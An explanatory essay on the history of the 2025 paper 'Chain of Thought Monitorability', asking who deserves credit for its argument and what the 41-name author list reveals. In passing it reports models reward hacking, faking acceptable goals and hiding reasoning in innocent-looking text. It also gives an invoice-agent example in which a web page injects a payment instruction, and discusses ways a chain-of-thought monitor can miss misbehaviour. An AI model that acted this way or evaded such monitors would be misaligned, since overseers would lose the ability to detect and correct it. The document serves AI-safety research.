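# Who deserves credit for the argument of the 2025 joint paper on chain-of-thought monitorability

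## The 2025 paper and what credit for it could mean

On 15 July 2025, 41 AI researchers from 15 organisations published a short paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), on the preprint server arXiv. They pointed out that the most capable language models now write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer or act. They argued that developers should read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and should take care not to lose the ability to read it. The paper consists of an argument built on earlier studies and recommendations to AI companies, with no new experiments. A revised version followed on 7 December.

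Other researchers had already made much of the paper's argument, and some of them are not among its 41 authors. Who deserves credit depends on which part of the argument is in question and on what "credit" means. Whether publishing under so many names hides who argued it first depends on the same two things.

### Reading a model's reasoning

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its *chain of thought* (CoT) is the text in which it works through a problem before it answers or acts. Users of earlier models could get this text by asking for it, typically by telling the model to think step by step. A *reasoning model* produces it without being asked because its developers trained it to, mostly by reinforcement learning. In this training, the model attempts many problems, and whatever led to rewarded answers is strengthened.

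*CoT monitoring* means having an automated system, usually another language model, read the chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its invoices. The agent opens a supplier's web page, where an attacker has planted an instruction to send money to a different account. The transfer looks normal in the payment log, but the chain of thought contains a line that Korbak and colleagues give as an example of what models write in such cases: "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". The monitor flags the transfer, and the company's software can then block it, replace it with a safer action or send it to a person for review.

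*CoT monitorability* is how well a chain of thought lets a monitor detect misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines it more broadly, as a monitor's ability to predict any property of interest in an agent's behaviour, including harmless ones. Under that definition, monitorability depends on both the model and the monitor, because a more capable monitor can predict more from the same text.

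*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects the process that produced the answer. Anthropic researchers proposed ways to measure it in *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, and found that models sometimes rely on their written reasoning and sometimes ignore it, depending on the task and model size.

A chain of thought can be faithful but hard to monitor, or the reverse. If the invoice agent writes only "pay it now", that may be accurate as far as it goes, but it is no use to the monitor. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports tests on several families of models, in which some models appeared faithful but were still hard to monitor because they left out key factors. The agent might also misdescribe how it reached its decision but still mention the website. Experiments in *CoT May Be Highly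 Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, suggest that "unfaithful" reasoning may hold enough information for monitoring in practice. This matters for credit because much of the earlier research measured faithfulness, and showing that chains of thought are unfaithful does not show that a monitor would fail.

### The six claims

The argument of the 2025 paper consists of six claims. A person could accept some and reject others, so each may have its own history.

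1. People can oversee a model by reading its written reasoning.
2. An automated monitor can do this reading on working systems.
3. Hard tasks force a model to put its reasoning into text.
4. Training can make that text uninformative.
5. New architectures can remove the text.
6. Developers should measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them in decisions about training and deployment.

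For claims 1 and 2, Korbak and colleagues rely on previously documented cases. When models exploit a flaw in their training rewards or tamper with data, their chain of thought often shows it, in phrases as blunt as "Let's hack". Researchers had also caught models pretending to have acceptable goals, and had noticed from the reasoning that some test results came from software bugs or memorised answers. OpenAI later tested claim 2 on a larger scale, with 13 evaluations across 24 environments. In almost every setting, a monitor with access to the chain of thought did substantially better than one given only actions and final outputs. However, monitorability was very low on one test of detecting sycophancy, the tendency to please or agree with the user too much.

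The argument depends most on claim 3, which is based on how the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, works. To produce a token, a transformer passes information upward through a fixed stack of layers. A result computed in a high layer can reach a low layer only through a token the model writes, which enters at the bottom of the stack on the next step. A calculation that needs more consecutive steps than the stack has room for must therefore pass through written tokens at some point.

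Korbak and colleagues derive from this what they call the *externalized reasoning property*. On sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand what it writes there. The first claim has theoretical support from a 2024 result by Li and colleagues on how much more a transformer can compute when it writes out intermediate steps. The second is an empirical assumption that a model that learned language from human text will keep using words in their human sense.

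Even if both halves hold, a monitor can miss things. The chain of thought might contain only the innocent steps while the incriminating ones stay in the model's activations, the internal numbers that nobody reads. Some dangerous acts may need little reasoning. And when a model writes out reasoning it could do without writing, the monitor depends on a habit that later training might remove. Korbak and colleagues concede all of this and admit that nobody knows how much of the success so far came from habit and how much from necessity. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk given four months after the paper came out, Korbak (2025) was more confident, arguing that researchers have overstated the case against faithfulness by studying tasks so easy that the model did not need its chain of thought.

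Claim 4 covers several ways training could make the written reasoning less useful for monitoring. If developers reward only final answers, the reasoning may drift away from legible English because the reward doesn't depend on its wording. If they reward the reasoning itself, for example for being short or inoffensive, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning that no longer matches how it decides. Training the answers to please people can also change the reasoning, because the same weights (the numerical settings that training adjusts) generate both. There is now some reassuring evidence about the first worry, drift from rewarding only final answers. OpenAI tracked monitorability through two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found no material decline. But two runs at one company are weak evidence, and the same researchers warn that much larger runs could turn out differently.

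Claim 5 is simpler. Researchers have built experimental models that reason in "latent space", passing vectors of numbers from step to step where an ordinary transformer would have to write words. Such a model could carry out a long plan without producing any text for people to read.

The recommendations in claim 6 are mild. Korbak and colleagues want developers to agree on standard evaluations, report the results in system cards (the technical documents that accompany a new model) and consider the scores alongside other factors. If monitorability fell during training, a company might go back to an earlier saved version of the model. It might also accept a small loss of monitorability if supervising the reasoning directly made the model much better aligned. They make no recommendation on whether to show chains of thought to users. Users could report problems, but publicity might push companies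 to train the reasoning until it looked safe, which is the danger in claim 4.

### What is new in "a new and fragile opportunity"

In the paper's subtitle, *A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety*, "new" refers to a new situation, not a new idea. OpenAI had released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, only ten months earlier, and Korbak and colleagues argue that such models changed what a chain of thought is good for. When a user prompts an ordinary chatbot to think aloud, the resulting text reflects the same training as its other writing, and that training rewards looking helpful and harmless. But when developers train a reasoning model with reinforcement learning, they can reward only the answer and leave the chain of thought that shapes it unscored. The chain of thought may therefore contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave.

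OpenAI draws the same contrast and likens the chain of thought to a private space where a person can think without fear of punishment. The contrast is probably one of degree, given the sideways pressure in claim 4, but it still explains the adjective. Korbak put it down to luck, because ten years earlier researchers had expected capable agents to be black boxes that reasoned in vectors, and it was far from clear that models reasoning in natural language would get there first.

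Korbak and colleagues do not claim in the paper to have been the first to propose reading a model's reasoning for oversight, and they do not give a history of the proposal. A complaint that they took credit for someone else's idea would therefore have to rest on what readers infer from the paper.

### Four kinds of credit

Credit for an idea can mean credit for any of four achievements: *stating* it first, which is what scholars usually mean by priority; *demonstrating* it, by building the thing and measuring whether it worked; *naming* it, which gives other people a way to find it and talk about it; and getting it *adopted*, so that researchers or companies change what they do. One person can do all four, but no single person did so for Claim 2, that an automated monitor can read the reasoning of working systems.

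Tamera Lanham suggested in a 2022 post that automated tools could scan a deployed model's reasoning for elements its overseers disapprove of. In *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild*, Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues (2023) presented a working monitor for AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model pursue a task by itself and records its "thoughts" next to each action. Just before any action that touched the internet or the file system, the monitor, itself a language model, scored the safety of the agent's output from 0 to 100. It halted the run if the score was too low.

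To test it, Naihin and colleagues took 1,965 outputs from real AutoGPT runs and replaced some of them with outputs they had written by hand, 30 unsafe and 27 off-task. The monitor caught 98.3% of the bad outputs in the test set, and 82.1% of its alarms were correct. This was a limited demonstration, because the bad outputs were artificial and AutoGPT was not a reasoning model in the later sense. No version of the experiment withheld only the thoughts, so the result doesn't show how much reading them helped. The closest test removed the agent's previous response, which lowered the monitor's F1 score, a combination of the two percentages above, from 89.4% to 86.8%. Removing any other component lowered it less.

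The name came from a third group, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, who brought the phrase "CoT monitoring" into the research literature in March 2025 in a study of reasoning models that cheat on coding tasks. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) also credits them with proposing monitorability as a more concrete alternative to faithfulness.

The 2025 paper's best claim to credit rests on the adoption of its argument. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, published an issue brief with the same main title, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The brief describes monitoring as a valuable layer of defence, and recommends that developers publish monitorability evaluations and, other things being equal, avoid training chains of thought to "look nice". It also recommends that they prefer architectures that need a chain of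 thought for long reasoning, at least until researchers have other tools that give similar insight. This last recommendation goes somewhat further than the 2025 paper, which the brief cites for both the architectural argument and the fragility of the opportunity.

Other signs of adoption are harder to interpret. By November 2025, Korbak could point to discussions of monitorability in system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But all three companies had employees among the authors, and OpenAI had researched the subject before the joint paper, so some of this might have happened anyway. The parties also overlap, since Bowen Baker, who led the March study, is one of the joint paper's senior authors. Even so, anyone who wants to credit claim 2 to a single name has at least four candidates, each with a fair case under one meaning of credit.

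The choice among these meanings matters to people who judge which safety work made a difference, such as grant-makers reviewing past decisions or researchers choosing what to do next. Naihin and colleagues wrote a short workshop paper whose funders included the US National Science Foundation and the foundation Open Philanthropy, each supporting one of the researchers. An evaluator who looks only at what companies adopted would probably trace the change to July 2025 and conclude that such small early projects achieved little, while large joint statements achieve a lot. An evaluator who considers only who made the argument first would give all the credit to a post from 2022, and would have no reason to fund the slow work of getting dozens of researchers at rival companies to agree on a text.

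## What the author list shows about who contributed

Korbak and colleagues ordered their 41 names by two conventions. The ends of the list follow the machine learning custom, in which the first author has usually done most of the work and the last has usually supervised it. The 36 names in between run alphabetically from Elizabeth Barnes to Wojciech Zaremba, as in a mathematics paper, so readers can't infer from their order who did more. The paper lists four endorsers separately.

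### First, middle and last

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni share first authorship. Bowen Baker, Rohin Shah and Vlad Mikulik, who are listed last, are equal senior authors. These placements were deliberate, since a fully alphabetical list would have put Baker first.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, gives the 41 names on its website as a single list, without the notes on equal authorship or the endorsers. A reader used to ordinary machine-learning papers might take Barnes, who is listed third, for the third-largest contributor, although her position is alphabetical.

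Many papers with long author lists include a statement of who did what, but this one does not. The nearest substitute is a remark Korbak made at the end of his November 2025 talk, when he described it as a position paper he had written with Balesni, with Baker, Mikulik and Shah as advisers. This matches the order of the names and is probably accurate as a rough division of labour. But it is a single sentence in which Korbak gives most of the credit to himself and Balesni, and it leaves out the other 36 authors.

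Outsiders therefore don't know what those 36 did. One might have argued over drafts for weeks or raised an objection that changed a recommendation, while another might have read the final version, agreed with it and sent no comments. Both would appear in the same alphabetical block. For nearly nine in ten authors, the list shows little more than that they were willing to have their names on the paper.

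The author list doesn't show that everyone on it agreed with every sentence. Korbak, Balesni, Mikulik and Shah announced the paper on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, and Shah answered many of the objections there. One reader quoted a sentence from the first paragraph of the introduction, according to which training ordinary chatbots to look helpful and harmless limits how far anyone can trust their chains of thought. Shah asked where the sentence came from, since he had searched the paper without finding it, probably because of a hyphen at a line break. He thought he disagreed with its general direction. After seeing the context, he endorsed the argument but wished the wording were slightly different. He added that at this level of detail there would be "some disagreement amongst the authors on the exact claims".

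The sentence is part of the paper's contrast between chatbots and reasoning models, which Shah considered peripheral. He cared much more about claim 3, that hard tasks force a model to put its reasoning into text. If he had written the paper alone, he might have weighted the two arguments differently.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the 36, also disagreed with Shah in the same discussion. Shah had argued that reasoning models write with good grammar although nobody rewards them for it, so their reasoning could stay readable without direct rewards too. Greenblatt replied with a sample of clipped, barely grammatical reasoning from an OpenAI model. Shah accepted that pressure to keep reasoning short could destroy the grammar. Both still thought there was a strong case for expecting readable reasoning on hard tasks. The authors seem to have agreed on the main argument but differed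 about the evidence around it, which is unsurprising for a paper with 41 names on it.

### The endorsers

The four endorsers are Samuel Bowman of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Hinton won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, and Schulman and Sutskever co-founded OpenAI. As endorsers, they support the paper but are not its authors. The label does not show whether they support every recommendation or whether any of them commented on a draft.

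The endorsers presumably did less of the writing than the first authors, but they did not necessarily contribute less to the argument than the authors in general. Among the endorsers, Bowman coauthored seven of the works the paper cites, including a 2023 study of faithfulness led by Tamera Lanham. Schulman coauthored two and Sutskever one. Yoshua Bengio and David Luan, who are authors, appear on none of the cited works.

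Counting citations is a crude test, because people can shape an argument through conversation or through work that nobody cites. Even so, Bowman's case shows that authorship of this paper is not the same as contribution to its ideas. Using the byline to rank who developed CoT monitoring would put Bowman below 41 people, several of whom may have taken up the subject long after he did.

### Where the authors worked

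The authors gave the following affiliations, counting each person once under the first organisation named.

| Affiliation | Authors | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 11 | Dafoe, Dragan, Emmons, Jenner, Krakovna, Legg, Lindner, Nanda, Orr, Phuong, Shah (senior) |
| OpenAI | 6 | Baker (senior), Chen, Farhi, Mądry, Pachocki, Zaremba |
| UK AI Security Institute | 6 | Bloom, Cooney, Irving, Korbak (first), Soto, Wang |
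| Anthropic | 5 | Benton, Hubinger, Mikulik (senior), Perez, Roger |
| Apollo Research | 2 | Balesni (first), Hobbhahn |
| Redwood Research | 2 | Greenblatt, Shlegeris |
| AI Futures Project | 1 | Kokotajlo |
| Amazon | 1 | Luan |
| Center for AI Safety | 1 | Hendrycks |
| Magic | 1 | Steinberger |
| Meta | 1 | Saxe |
| METR | 1 | Barnes |
| Scale AI | 1 | Michael |
| Truthful AI | 1 | Evans |
| University of Montreal | 1 | Bengio |
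| **Total** | **41** | |

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together account for 22 of the 41 authors. Four more worked at other companies, six at the British government's institute, and nine at a university or an independent research group. Bengio and Owain Evans each gave a second affiliation, and counting those brings the number of organisations to 17.

The five people with distinct roles came from five different organisations, and each of the three leading AI companies supplied one senior author. The list doesn't show whether this was a coincidence, a result of who was working on the subject, or a deliberate choice. Spreading the roles this way would make sense for a paper meant to persuade rival companies, since none of them could dismiss it as a competitor's project.

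The totals also don't measure how much each organisation contributed. Balesni might have done more work on the text than eleven Google DeepMind employees combined. The totals also depend on where people worked in July 2025. By November, Korbak had moved from the UK institute to OpenAI, which would change the count from six each to seven for OpenAI and five for the institute.

The authors state that they speak for themselves and not necessarily for their institutions. Readers can easily mistake a list of employers for a list of supporters. In the Futurism article *Top AI Researchers Concerned They’re Losing the Ability to Understand What They’ve Created*, Al-Sibai counted Elon Musk's company xAI among the firms that the paper had brought together, on the grounds that Dan Hendrycks advises it. But Hendrycks signed the paper as a member of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit.

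Still, the disclaimer has limited force because some of the individuals hold senior positions at their companies. The author list includes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, as well as Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind. Their authorship doesn't bind their companies, but an employee who raised the paper's concerns at work could reasonably expect to be heard.

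### Why they published together

Baker told the news site TechCrunch, in an interview Al-Sibai quotes, that he saw a position paper of this kind as "a mechanism to get more research and attention on this topic" before the opportunity disappeared. Two people could have published such a paper, but well-known names attract attention, so his reason probably also helps explain the length of the author list.

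Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the 36, gave an explanation that depends more directly on having many authors. In the LessWrong discussion, he wrote that companies would by default move to models that reason in vectors, or start training chains of thought to look nice. He said the paper had created common knowledge of the dangers of both. He hoped this would prevent or at least delay that outcome, though he acknowledged that "it doesn't commit anyone to anything".

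Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose a safety researcher objects to a plan to build a model that reasons in latent space. Her manager replies that a competitor will build one anyway, and that nobody there sees a problem. Before July 2025, she might have had only private conversations to cite in response. Now she can show him a public paper that describes the danger and carries the names of senior people at that competitor. The competitor may still go ahead, but the manager can no longer assume that its researchers haven't considered the danger.

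A long author list suits the goal of getting the argument adopted because it shows who was willing to be named and where they worked. Who wrote which paragraph hardly matters for that goal. The list is a poor record of who originated or developed the argument, and none of the participants' stated reasons have to do with keeping such a record.

### Who is missing

LessWrong commenter Raphael Roche was encouraged to see "all the major actors in AI safety sign a common publication", and hoped the partnership might grow into something like the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science. Kokotajlo replied that a notable absence was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI since long before language models became capable. Kokotajlo believed nobody had invited MIRI to take part.

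That is hedged, second-hand testimony from one person. It deserves some weight because Kokotajlo was an author, but his wording suggests that he did not send the invitations. Neither MIRI nor the paper's organisers appear to have confirmed it.

If he is right, MIRI's absence is not evidence of whether it agreed with the paper. Readers cannot tell from an author list who declined and who was never asked, and the difference matters a great deal if they treat the list as a measure of consensus. MIRI's absence also matters for credit, because the organisation tried in 2021 to build a dataset of visible reasoning for training language models. Readers who take the 41 names for a complete list of "major actors" would not think to look for MIRI's part in the history of the idea.

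### Other ways to record contributions

Researchers in other fields have had decades of trouble with long author lists, and have devised several remedies. Three of them could apply here.

#### Listing roles

CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, is a standard list of 14 roles that many scientific publishers ask authors to choose from. An author can have several roles and share any of them with others, with an optional note on whether each person led, contributed equally or gave support.

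Many CRediT roles, such as data curation, software and formal analysis, would have few or no names beside them because the paper has no new experiments. The useful roles would be conceptualization, writing the original draft, reviewing and editing, supervision and project administration. Going by Korbak's talk, he and Balesni would have written the original draft, and the three senior authors would at least have supervised. Authors who commented on a draft would be listed under reviewing and editing, but CRediT has no role for those who only agreed.

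A table of contributor roles would answer most of the questions that the present list leaves open. But "reviewing and editing" covers both a researcher who forced the rewriting of a section and one who corrected a date. "Conceptualization" refers to the ideas and aims of the project, so it could credit whoever thought of writing a joint paper without showing who first thought of reading a model's reasoning. Contributors also report their own roles, and 41 people would have to agree on them. A senior figure included mainly to lend weight to the paper might not want the table to show that.

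#### Separating authors from collaborators

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) takes a stricter approach, in which a person must satisfy four conditions to be an author:

1. a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
2. drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content;
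3. final approval of the version to be published;
4. agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that questions about its accuracy or integrity are properly investigated and resolved.

Journals that follow these rules list other contributors in the acknowledgements. Large groups may also publish under a collective name and identify some members as authors and the rest as non-author collaborators. Medical databases can index these collaborators separately.

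The rules are a useful test, though they don't bind a preprint on AI. Korbak and Balesni would almost certainly pass. The senior authors would pass if their advice shaped the argument and they reviewed the text critically, which seems likely. Anyone who only read and approved the finished paper would fail the first condition and probably the second. The byline might shrink to five names or stay close to 41, depending on what the other 36 did.

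The first condition is hard to apply to a paper that consists of an argument. In a clinical trial, it is fairly clear who designed the study and who collected the data. Here, someone who raised one decisive objection might have contributed more to the "conception" than someone who spent days polishing paragraphs. The fourth condition also fits awkwardly, because one of the senior authors expected his colleagues to differ over exact claims, although a person can be answerable for a text and still wish that a sentence in it were different.

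Crediting "five authors and 36 collaborators" would be more exact, if that is how the work was divided. The main drawback is that it would suggest less agreement across the industry, which would weaken the paper's purpose. Some of the 36 might also have refused the lesser title, since researchers build careers on authorship and gain little from being listed as collaborators.

#### Separating the text from the signatures

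The last option is to publish a short text under its writers' names and invite other people to sign. AI researchers were already familiar with this approach. In May 2023 more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's head Demis Hassabis (Goudarzi, 2023). Two months earlier more than 1,000 people had signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for six months.

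Under this approach, Korbak and Balesni would have published the full paper, perhaps with their three advisers, and attached a paragraph for others to sign. The paragraph might have said that chains of thought are useful for oversight, and that developers should consider this before doing anything that would make them unreadable. Readers would not have mistaken the signatories for writers. The 2025 paper already does this on a small scale by listing four endorsers, and it could easily have listed more people the same way.

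Readers give a signature on a one-sentence statement little weight, because people sign when they agree with its general drift and have little opportunity to change it. Co-authors can demand changes to a paper, and have a reason to, because critics may hold them responsible for the result. Such demands may have helped to produce this paper's many caveats and mild recommendations. Jacob Hilton, an AI researcher who commented on the LessWrong post, praised the mildness. He expected companies to break any fixed rule against training on the chain of thought once breaking it became useful enough, and thought it wise to ask only that developers weigh the downsides.

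A signed statement can also leave credit unclear. The 2023 statement listed its signatories but not who wrote the sentence, so it gives less information about its authorship than the 2025 paper does.

#### The form they chose

The authors had good reasons to choose ordinary joint authorship. It gave busy people at rival companies a familiar kind of recognition and a right to object to the text. It avoided a negotiation over 41 sets of roles at a time when, according to the paper, the opportunity might not last. It also produced a list of names that could serve the purpose Kokotajlo described. The separate labels for first authors, senior authors and endorsers preserved some information about roles.

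The paper could still have included a contribution statement. Two sentences would have been enough, one like Korbak's remark in his talk and another on whether the remaining authors had commented on drafts or had agreed with the conclusions. All 41 names could have stayed on the list. The main drawback would have been a weaker impression that 41 people had worked out the argument together, but readers were better off without that impression if it was wrong.

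Even a contribution statement would have covered only people who took part in the paper. CRediT roles, ICMJE collaborators and signatures all describe a person's relation to one text. The paper gives no history of the idea, so someone who had published the same idea years earlier but did not work on the paper could receive credit only through its citations.

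## Who first proposed reading a model's reasoning to oversee it

In August 2022, Tamera Lanham published the first two claims of the 2025 paper, almost three years before its 41 authors did. She proposed that people oversee a language model by reading its written reasoning, and that automated tools do the reading once the model is in use. Most parts of her proposal were older, since other researchers had already taught models to explain their reasoning before answering or had called for models that would be easier to monitor, though usually with a different aim.

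### Explanations before answers

In 2017 Wang Ling and colleagues, in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, trained a model on algebra word problems with worked solutions in ordinary language. The model learned to write a worked solution, or "rationale", before giving its answer. They mainly wanted the model to solve more problems, since a worked solution breaks a hard problem into steps that are easier to learn.

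In 2018, Oana-Maria Camburu and colleagues gave another reason for reading a model's reasoning. Their models predicted whether one sentence follows from another, which a model can often get right by picking up on a telltale word. Their "Explain-Then-Predict" model wrote an explanation first and chose its answer from that explanation. They argued that people could then better trust that a correct answer was reached "for the right reasons". This is close to claim 1, but they were worried about lucky guesses. The model took no actions, and nobody suspected it of concealing anything.

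In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues called for people to monitor models in operation, because the usual tests on a fixed set of cases can miss rare failures that appear only when the system is running. They wrote that monitoring would be easier if a model's outputs "accurately, honestly, and faithfully" represented what it understood. They did not mention written reasoning, and a model could meet their request just by reporting how confident it was. The 2025 paper later listed Hendrycks among its 41 authors and John Schulman, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, among its four endorsers.

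The term "chain of thought" dates from January 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large models solved more reasoning problems if the prompt contained worked examples. They wrote that one advantage of the method was that it gave "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", though fully characterising the computation behind an answer remained an open question. A developer could read the chain of thought to find where a calculation had gone wrong, but Wei and colleagues did not propose reading it to catch a model misbehaving.

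People dispute who discovered chain-of-thought prompting. The writer Gwern keeps an online *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, which lists examples that users of the language model GPT-3 posted in 2020 on Twitter and the anonymous forum 4chan. In one, GPT-3 does arithmetic in a scene with a character from a visual novel. If these examples are what they appear to be, hobbyists found the technique well before Google's researchers named it. That has little bearing on claims 1 and 2, because people can try to get better arithmetic from a chatbot without thinking about how to supervise it.

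### Paying people to write down thoughts

In November 2021, MIRI (2021) announced the Visible Thoughts Project, the earliest attempt covered here to make a model's reasoning visible specifically for safety. MIRI hypothesized that a language model would be easier to understand if it learned to write out thoughts before producing its output.

To teach a model this, MIRI wanted people to write long interactive stories in which a player types an action and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next. Before each passage, the writer would write down what the dungeon master was thinking, such as who else had heard a shout in the dining hall, or what the player was probably wondering about. The player would see only the story, but the system's operators would also see the thoughts.

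MIRI estimated that it needed about 100 stories of 1,000 steps each, or some 30 million words, which would take one author 20 years. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten stories and a further $1 million to anyone who could produce them at scale.

Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, hoped that an untrained observer could use the thoughts to predict how the story would develop, and that someone who disliked a turn in the story could edit the thoughts to get a different one. The first hope is close to OpenAI's later definition of monitorability as the ability to predict a model's behaviour. Editing the thoughts tests whether they affect the story.

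One reader of the announcement doubted that the thoughts would reveal anything about how the model wrote the story, since it might learn to predict the two by unrelated mechanisms. Another replied that the order mattered. A thought that comes after a passage only rationalises it, but one that comes before becomes part of the text from which the model generates the passage. The thought can then influence the passage, though this isn't guaranteed.

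MIRI did not present the underlying idea as new. Soares wrote that many AI safety proposals already relied on AIs having thoughts that people could interpret in some form, and he named Evan Hubinger, Paul Christiano, Chris Olah and Jan Leike as people whose work included such proposals. He wrote that this assumption was implicit in the claim that people would be able to inspect an AI's thinking for early signs of deception. He had little hope for such plans but wanted evidence on whether modern models could be made to have interpretable thoughts.

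By 2021 a broad version of claim 1 was already familiar enough for a sceptic to summarise it. In much of the earlier work, however, "thoughts" could mean whatever researchers managed to extract from a network's internals. The Visible Thoughts Project narrowed the term to text that the model writes before its output. The project included no automated monitor, and its announcement describes a dataset and a training plan but reports no results.

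MIRI shut the project down. Its website gives the date as 31 May 2023 in one place and 31 May 2024 in another. The later year is more likely, because the project was recruiting writers until October 2023.

### Supervising the process

In April 2022 Ought, a non-profit research laboratory, set out a related idea (Ought 2022). It distinguished *process-based* systems, whose developers supervise the individual steps of reasoning, from *outcome-based* systems, whose developers supervise only the final result.

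One of its examples is an AI that advises a business on product launches and hiring. An outcome-based adviser learns from the returns its decisions bring, and optimises for whatever looks good in hindsight. A process-based adviser learns to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools to help evaluate them thoroughly. Ought preferred the process-based approach for two reasons. In the short term, it works for tasks such as long-range forecasting, where results arrive too late to learn from. In the long term, it avoids rewarding powerful systems for gaming the measure of success.

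Ought's approach relies on reasoning that people can follow, so it belongs to the history of claim 1. But Ought's supervisors shape the reasoning in advance by dividing a task into steps and checking that the system carries out each one properly, whereas a CoT monitor reads whatever the model writes. This difference later became important because supervising the steps during training is one of the things that might make them uninformative.

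Ought was not the only source of process supervision. The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky cited Ought's post when he discussed the idea but, according to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, said he got it mainly from Christiano.

### A proposal for oversight

On 3 August 2022 Lanham published *Externalized reasoning oversight* on LessWrong. She was new to AI safety and wrote the post as part of SERI MATS, a training programme for researchers entering the field. She proposed to make a language model think out loud and "use the reasoning itself as a channel for oversight". She used the term "externalized reasoning" for prompting strategies, such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reads a question and writes out reasoning steps before answering.

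She set three conditions for this to work.

1. Researchers must be able to test whether the reasoning is authentic.
2. Developers must be able to build models whose reasoning passes the tests.
3. Someone or something must oversee the reasoning.

Lanham admitted that "authentic" was vague. She wanted it to cover whatever would let people trust that reasoning they disapproved of could not go undetected. Overseers can edit a chain of thought as well as read it, and she saw this as a way to test whether the text causes the answer. If someone changes a crucial step and the answer stays the same, the step may not have affected the answer. She had drafted several tests but kept them in a separate document behind a simple puzzle, so that web crawlers would not add them to the training data of future models. She thought the tests were far from foolproof, even taken together.

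To meet the second condition, she suggested building models with fewer layers, which can do less computation internally and so may depend more on what they write. She also suggested training a second network to guess the final answer from the model's internal state while the model was still reasoning, then training the model to make those guesses fail. That should leave less of the answer in the internal state and make the model rely more on the text. She recognized that these models would have to be about as capable as ordinary ones, or developers would have no reason to use them.

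The third condition contains claim 2. While a model was in use, automated tools could scan its reasoning for signs of deception or of plans to gain power, and these tools could be simpler than the model. They would check the reasoning in real time, so that they could block any action based on it before it took effect and raise an alarm. The monitor of the invoice-paying agent works in essentially this way. Alternatively, developers could train the model to reason in ways that people approved of, although she warned that this might teach it to hide its reasoning.

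Lanham stated both claims in some detail, and for the same purpose as the 2025 paper. She had no experiments showing that a monitor would catch anything, and she wrote about ordinary language models prompted to reason step by step. She called the proposal a sketch and invited others to develop it.

#### Objections and a reply from Ought

Several readers thought Lanham's proposal would fail. One pointed out that when people drive a species to extinction, they usually do it unintentionally, by changing the environment for some other purpose. An AI might likewise cause a catastrophe as a side effect, without ever thinking about people. An overseer would then find no bad thoughts to flag and would have to work out the consequences of a complicated plan by itself. Lanham replied that her proposal addressed the different danger of models reasoning in ways people would reject. She suggested that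 several differently trained models might look for harmful side effects, and thought conspiring would be harder for them if they could communicate only in readable text.

Another reader observed that people often deceive themselves even in private verbal thought, by finding acceptable reasons for decisions they have already made. A language model might do the same. Lanham answered that good tests should detect reasoning that had not caused the conclusion. But a third reader suspected that confirming this in general would be as hard as understanding the inside of the network, which reading the text was meant to make unnecessary. The dispute was about condition 1, which Lanham later investigated at Anthropic by leading a 2023 experimental study of faithfulness.

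Someone at Ought replied more sympathetically, strongly agreeing that the direction was promising and calling it similar to Ought's own bet on supervising process. Ought hoped to get authentic reasoning by breaking a task into separate steps, none of which had access to the whole context. It avoided training the entire chain of reasoning at once towards a final result, a possibility Lanham had left open. It had also started building tools for inspecting the steps. For instance, if a system had to find out whether a medical study had used a placebo, its developers could check the input and output of a single step to find where things went wrong.

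The exchange shows that the two projects had developed separately until then, or at least that the person from Ought saw them as distinct projects with a common idea. It also shows that people working on each project knew of the other by August 2022.

### A working monitor

In October 2023 Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both later among the joint paper's 41 authors, published *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*. They already took claim 1, that people might use a model's written steps to monitor it, as their starting point. They stress-tested the claim by studying how a model could defeat such monitoring with reasoning encoded in innocent-looking text.

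Naihin and colleagues presented their monitor, AgentMonitor, a month later. They needed it because AutoGPT's developers tested the agent automatically on the open internet, potentially after every change to its code, and people could not watch every run. The 29 test tasks ranged from fixing a typo in a program to building an interactive web page. AutoGPT might be running on someone's own computer with full access to it, so a single bad command could do permanent damage.

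Each AutoGPT output contained a block of "thoughts", with the agent's reasoning, plan and some self-criticism, followed by a command. AgentMonitor, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, received both parts together with the task, the agent's prompt and its previous output. It wrote a short assessment and then a safety score. The researchers tried every possible threshold on their training data and chose to stop the run at any score below 68. A separate fixed rule gave a score of zero to any command that opened a file or website outside an approved list.

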